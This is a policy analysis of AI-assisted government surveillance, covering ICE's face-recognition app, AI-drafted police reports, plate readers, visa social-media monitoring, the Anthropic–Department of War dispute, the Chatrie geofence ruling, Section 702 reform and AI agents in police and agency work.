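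Two months earlier, three senators had also asked ICE to stop using the app. *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App* (2025), from Sen. Edward Markey's office, warned that scanning people on demand threatens privacy and free speech "even when accurate." Records reviewed by Wired indicate that the app's design prevents it from reliably identifying people in the street, according to an extract in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

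DHS told The Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight," with "strict limits" on access to the data, its use and how long the department keeps it. Agents can use the app to identify people who aren't carrying identification, which can end a stop quickly. But keeping an image of a citizen's face for 15 years doesn't shorten the stop, and DHS didn't explain in its public statement why it needs to keep the image that long.

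Illinois and Chicago sued the administration on January 12, 2026, alleging that DHS has used the app more than 100,000 times nationwide. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes several encounters from the complaint. Chicago resident Jesus Gutierrez told agents he was a citizen but had no identification with him. Agents allegedly handcuffed him and put him in an unmarked vehicle, then released him after a scan confirmed his citizenship. In Aurora, a teenager said he was a citizen, and the agent dealing with him asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

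The plaintiffs argue that Congress allowed DHS to collect biometric data inside the country only after it has started removal proceedings, but that agents now scan people first and look for grounds to detain them afterward. They also rely on the Illinois constitution's explicit protection of privacy. The argument from federal law looks stronger, because states usually cannot regulate how federal officers do their jobs. The complaint also alleges that by February 2025 DHS had rescinded a 2023 directive that required bias testing and oversight by its privacy and civil rights offices. The directive had also let citizens opt out of face recognition used for purposes other than law enforcement, though this would not necessarily have helped someone agents stopped on the street.

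Minnesota officials filed a parallel suit over immigration agents' street encounters. In Maine, people who observe ICE operations have sued. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports on court records showing how CBP can use ICE's data about a person in its screening. In *EPIC v. Mullin*, announced in July 2026, EPIC challenges DHS records on the First Amendment activity of legal observers and protesters. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the app's scans are lawful.

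Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would restrict government use of face recognition. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act would forbid ICE and CBP to acquire or use face recognition and other biometric identification systems, and would make them delete the data they have collected for those systems. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue over violations (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). EPIC endorsed the bill within a week. On September 30, Senator Markey introduced a broader bill to stop the government's use of face recognition and other biometric surveillance. He and Jayapal led a similar effort in 2023, which failed. In *Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition*, EFF also calls on Congress to end this use "immediately."

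In November 2025, CBP extended the technology to local police by releasing a second app, Mobile Identify, for officers who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

### Police reports that AI drafts

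The ACLU has also told police departments not to use software that writes their reports. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, examined Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model, at the time OpenAI's GPT-4, to turn the transcript into a first-person account. The officer edits the draft and swears to it.

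Language models invent facts, and speech recognition makes more errors with Black English, so a transcription error can end up stated as fact in a police report. Axon offered a setting that inserts absurd details, such as a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft, but its chief executive said most agencies wouldn't use it.

Stanley's stronger objection is that reading an AI-written draft before recalling an incident can change an officer's memory, which is separate evidence from the camera footage. An officer who lacked grounds for a search might even find them in background audio that he never heard at the time. Having to write the report also reminds officers of the legal limits on a stop or a search. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but Stanley's objection would still apply to them.

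Axon did not keep the original drafts. An executive said this was "by design," to spare customers "disclosure headaches." Without the draft, a defense lawyer can't tell which words came from the officer. California responded to that objection in 2025 with a law requiring departments to keep the first draft.

There is little evidence on whether the software saves time, but a randomized trial in one department, which Stanley cites, found that officers who had it wrote their reports no faster. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* describes a later study in which 92 senior law enforcement officers did no better than chance at telling AI-assisted reports from ordinary ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by an amount that would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. That finding is modest, because the raters were judging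 how accurate a report seemed, and a p-value of .038 is not very strong when a study compares several qualities at once. The failure to detect AI text matters more in practice, because supervisors can't give it extra scrutiny if they don't recognize it.

Stanley suggested having officers dictate their own accounts, using software to transcribe and tidy them, and keeping the recordings. This would save typing and preserve the officer's memory as separate evidence.

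### License plate readers

A license plate reader is a camera system that records passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, found that machine errors accounted for only about a third of the plate reader mistakes in the cases it identified. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misinterpreted the data. After an attempted carjacking in 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo. They had no plate number, so they searched by the car's appearance. The system found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, and officers arrested all three people in it.

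EFF and the ACLU of Northern California are more concerned about what police can learn from accurate records. They sued San Jose in November 2025, arguing that police need a warrant to search the city's stored plate-reader records of where drivers have been. Another suit over plate readers followed in San Diego in September 2026. A warrant rule for stored records is narrower than the bans on face recognition and would still let police respond to a live alert for a stolen car.

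A warrant requirement could also discourage some officers from searching plate records for evidence that a suspect is innocent, unless courts let them search with the suspect's consent. In Dillon's case, the search pointed toward his innocence, and the ACLU complains that the officer left the result out of his warrant application.

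## Warrants for AI searches of pooled and purchased data, and the first AI agents

A warrant rule for plate-reader records would protect one kind of database. Federal agencies can also use phone locations, browsing records, social media posts and intercepted messages, and AI can analyze all of these together. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC want stricter legal limits on these uses of data, including requiring a judge's approval for more of them. But courts have not settled whether an agency conducts a Fourth Amendment search when it buys data or runs AI over data it already holds.

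### Monitoring visa holders' speech

In October 2025 EFF and two other legal organizations sued the State Department and DHS on behalf of the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. EFF alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search visa holders' social media accounts for opinions the administration dislikes, and that officials have publicized the program to intimidate people. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* page describes a further complaint, that people already living in the country who reapply for visas must make their profiles public and that the government counts a refusal against them.

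Anyone can read a public post, so a Fourth Amendment claim would be weak. The unions rely instead on the First Amendment and on the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency action. They mainly object that officials single people out for their views. Courts give the government wide latitude over visas, but it is hard to say how far that latitude extends to the speech of people who already live lawfully in the United States.

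The unions surveyed their members, and among respondents who knew of the program, more than 60 percent in the UAW and more than 30 percent in the CWA said they had changed what they did on social media. For noncitizens, the figures were over 80 percent and over 40 percent. One member decided not to report a wage theft claim. Because the percentages leave out members who had never heard of the program, and worried members may have been more likely to answer, the percentages do not measure the effect on the unions as a whole.

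On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the unions have standing (the right to bring the claim) both for themselves and for their members. The ACLU's clients lost on that issue in *Clapper*, but the program there was secret, and these unions say officials advertised this one. Hellerstein has not decided whether the monitoring is constitutional, and the docket showed no order restricting it as of mid-November.

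An EFF lawyer said when the unions sued that AI allows monitoring "on a scale that was never possible with human review alone." Scale also creates a statistical problem when the people officials are looking for are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million account holders are planning violence, and that software catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the right people and about 100,000 of the wrong ones, so a flagged person has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a real threat. In general, that chance is

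*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of real threats in the population, *s* is the share of them that the software catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. Reducing *f* to 0.01 percent would still leave about ten innocent people for every real threat.

The numbers are invented, but any search of a whole population for something very rare has this problem. A false alarm does little harm if an analyst discards it after a minute, but a lot if an official revokes someone's visa because of it. The problem shrinks when investigators first use other evidence to narrow the population, which is roughly what probable cause requires.

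### What agencies buy, and what "lawful" allows

In a contract dispute in early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use." In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026), who runs EPIC's surveillance oversight program, cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted to analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

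After talks failed, the department issued a notice against Anthropic under a procurement law on supply-chain risks. The company asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the notice and to suspend it during the review. In their March brief supporting that request, the ACLU and CDT argued that a promise to use AI lawfully would offer little protection.

Their argument begins with data brokers, companies that collect personal data from apps, websites and records and sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a January 2021 memo that it was buying location data from American smartphones. It keeps the American locations in a separate database, which analysts need only internal approval to search. The agency had approved just five such searches in the previous two and a half years, but AI could make searching much more tempting. U.S. Special Operations Command bought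 access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one elsewhere. Another broker sold military customers data from apps including a popular Muslim prayer app. Several defense agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), have bought records that can reveal web browsing.

The lack of names in many location files offers little protection. If a phone is at one address at night and one office on weekdays, other records can usually identify its owner. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone. AI can do this matching in bulk and add each person's browsing and posts.

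Existing statutes do not prohibit the purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from certain communications and computing providers, which do not include data brokers. The department maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) does not cover purchases either. Its manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it, and the manual counts information for sale as publicly available.

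The remaining protection is the Fourth Amendment, but intelligence officials read *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on cell-phone location records, narrowly. The Defense Intelligence Agency has said that the decision does not address purchases or national security techniques. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence described other possible arguments, including that the seller can consent to the sale without asking the person the data describes. The consent argument is probably the best, because *Carpenter* involved a court order, and a broker that sells to any paying customer is not compelled to hand over data. But the panel also warned that purchased data "can be misused to pry into private lives."

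The ACLU and CDT also distrust the government's judgment of what is lawful, because officials often make that judgment in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every domestic phone call under a law that covered only records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The public learned that the government was interpreting the law this broadly only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the program.

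In their brief, the ACLU and CDT described surveillance in detail, but their legal argument was that the government may not punish Anthropic for advocating limits on AI. They asked the court to suspend the notice on that ground. They did not ask for a ruling on any surveillance program, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the government from buying data. In a footnote, they also questioned the limits Anthropic had set, since the company had reportedly not objected to AI analysis of data collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages.

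The department could reasonably reply that a software vendor should not decide what intelligence agencies may do. Anthropic is not an elected body, and its next contract could have different terms. In his June testimony for EFF, Guariglia told lawmakers that Congress should write the rules when the military tries to override a company's safeguards. EFF opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, a stricter position than a contract clause.

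### *Chatrie* and the phones near a robbery

Three months after the brief, the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), considered location data that police had obtained with a warrant. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but video showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the devices that were in a given area at a given time.

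The company was Google, whose Location History service, if a user had turned it on, logged the phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-meter radius. They then picked three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

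Five justices held that obtaining this data was a Fourth Amendment search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan responded that one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that a time limit does little to restrain officers who can choose any two hours from a complete record.

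The government's other main argument was that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on without saying in the prompt how often it would record them. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email, requires some sort of opt-in. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

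Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed there had been a search, but he would abandon the test based on expectations of privacy. He treated the records as Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export or delete them, and Google had promised to guard them against unauthorized access, so Gorsuch counted them among the "effects" the Fourth Amendment protects.

Justice Alito wrote the main dissent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined parts of it. He thought Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily, as a bank customer shares records with a bank. He also objected that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

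The justices left the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if it was invalid, Chatrie may lose, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained by relying in good faith on a defective warrant. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that the second and third stages were unlawful, because the warrant let officers decide whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

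EFF expects the decision to protect other kinds of app data, because the majority compared location records to the emails, photographs and calendars that people regard as their own. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the ruling as narrow and incremental, and as showing "nothing" about whether the government may buy equally revealing data from brokers.

Both sides of the debate over data purchases can cite the opinion. Kagan worried about government access to everyone's movements, and an agency gets that access whether it pays or presents a court order. But she also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal they can consult and edit, whereas few people have ever seen a broker's file on them. Gorsuch's theory is also harder to apply to purchased data, because someone who can't edit or delete the broker's copy has a weaker claim to own it, especially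 if the app's terms allowed the sale.

A court can settle the question only if someone who knows about a purchase challenges it. A defense lawyer can challenge a warrant, but a subscription to a data service may never appear in the case file. The ACLU and CDT add that agencies sometimes use "parallel construction," recreating the trail of evidence from another source to conceal how they first found it.

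### What the groups want from Congress

*Chatrie* took seven years from the robbery to reach the decision stage at the Supreme Court, and legislation could be faster and clearer. EFF's first request is for Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying digital data about people that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024, but it lapsed because the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Guariglia urged Congress to enact it in June 2026, noting that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has created a streamlined marketplace where intelligence agencies can buy personal data.

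*Chatrie* would probably strengthen the bill, because the bill's ban depends on when the government needs a warrant, and the Court has now extended Fourth Amendment protection to even a short stretch of phone location data. The bill would do less about data that needs no warrant, such as public posts. A ban on purchases also would not by itself govern how AI analyzes records an agency obtained some other way.

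The groups' other main objection is to Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government target foreigners abroad for surveillance without a warrant. The ACLU and CDT cite a government report of nearly 300,000 targets. The program collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages between those targets and Americans. Analysts can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant, a practice critics call the backdoor search loophole.

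Scott argued in April 2026 that Congress should not renew Section 702 without closing both this loophole and the one for purchased data. EPIC has endorsed two bills that would each close both loopholes, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. EFF also wants "meaningful reform" of Section 702, which Guariglia said in June was still one of the NSA's major ways of getting Americans' communications from companies.

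Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so looking through them is not a new search. They also say that analysts often need to check an American's name early in an investigation, before they can show probable cause, and that the American may be the intended victim of a foreign plot or cyberattack. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told senators in 2023 that a warrant requirement would amount to a "de facto ban" on these searches. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

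The officials' point about victims has some force, but a law could make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent to a search. A decision made public in January 2025 weakened their claim that a later search needs no separate justification. A federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for an American resident's messages without a warrant, although she allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. AI adds to the case for a warrant rule, because under the old practice an analyst at least had to choose whose name to search for. If software reads the whole collection and suggests names, Congress would also have to decide whether that counts as searching for an American.

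EFF's third request is for disclosure. Guariglia wants a law limiting the executive branch's power to decide alone what stays classified, and more visibility for members of Congress into what agencies do with AI. He warned that government secrecy, combined with vendors' trade secrets, could hide a system's mistakes from the people it harms. Agencies have good reason to conceal the names of targets and some of their methods, but it is harder to see why they would need to conceal how often a system is wrong. An error rate would show whether false alarms far outnumber real leads.

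### AI agents

Guariglia's testimony was for a hearing on cybersecurity, and he discussed AI agents mainly in that context. Coding agents have greatly reduced the skill needed to find security flaws in existing software, so he urged the government to disclose the flaws it discovers and help fix them instead of keeping them for espionage. The NSA once kept a flaw secret so it could use an exploit called EternalBlue, which hostile actors later used too. As AI makes flaws easier to find, rivals are more likely to discover the same ones, so keeping a flaw secret is less useful to the agency and leaves everyone else exposed.

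Guariglia's objections to surveillance were about what AI can infer from combined data and about officials who approve its conclusions without checking them. Both apply to agents, especially the second. He noted that police already use real-time crime centers, whose AI-enhanced platforms can combine information from hundreds of sources. After a robbery, an agent in such a center could search plate records, pick out a car, look up its owner and search for the owner's associates before an officer had read the first result, without a person making the choice behind any of these steps.

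Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie* suggests how a judge might respond, although she was writing about human officers. She objected that the warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list of phones. A judge could require police to state an agent's criteria in the warrant application and to return for approval before the agent moves from anonymous data to identifying people. The department would also need to log every search the agent ran, including those whose results pointed away from the suspect.

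Agents could cause a less visible version of the problem in ordinary government offices. Federal agencies must consider significant public comments on a proposed rule, and a popular proposal can attract many thousands of comments. An agent could group the duplicates, summarize the arguments and draft replies, which would save staff much tedious work. But it could also group an unusual, important objection with form letters. Officials who read only the summary would not know they had missed the objection, and neither would the person who wrote it. Keeping the original comments linked to the summary and having staff read a random sample from each group would catch some of these errors with little extra work.

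EFF wants strict limits on what the government does with AI, but not on which models companies may release. Guariglia told Congress that companies should not have to ask permission to publish even frontier models, the most capable ones. He argued that the government can deal with the security risks by hardening its own systems: installing updates promptly, keeping accurate inventories and using programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This would help against attackers using either new American models or foreign ones, and it would avoid giving officials control over a technology that many people use for research and expression.

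The weakness in Guariglia's argument is that attackers could use a newly released model immediately against critical systems that might take years to replace. He himself warned that many of these systems go a long time without updates and that some may be impossible to patch.
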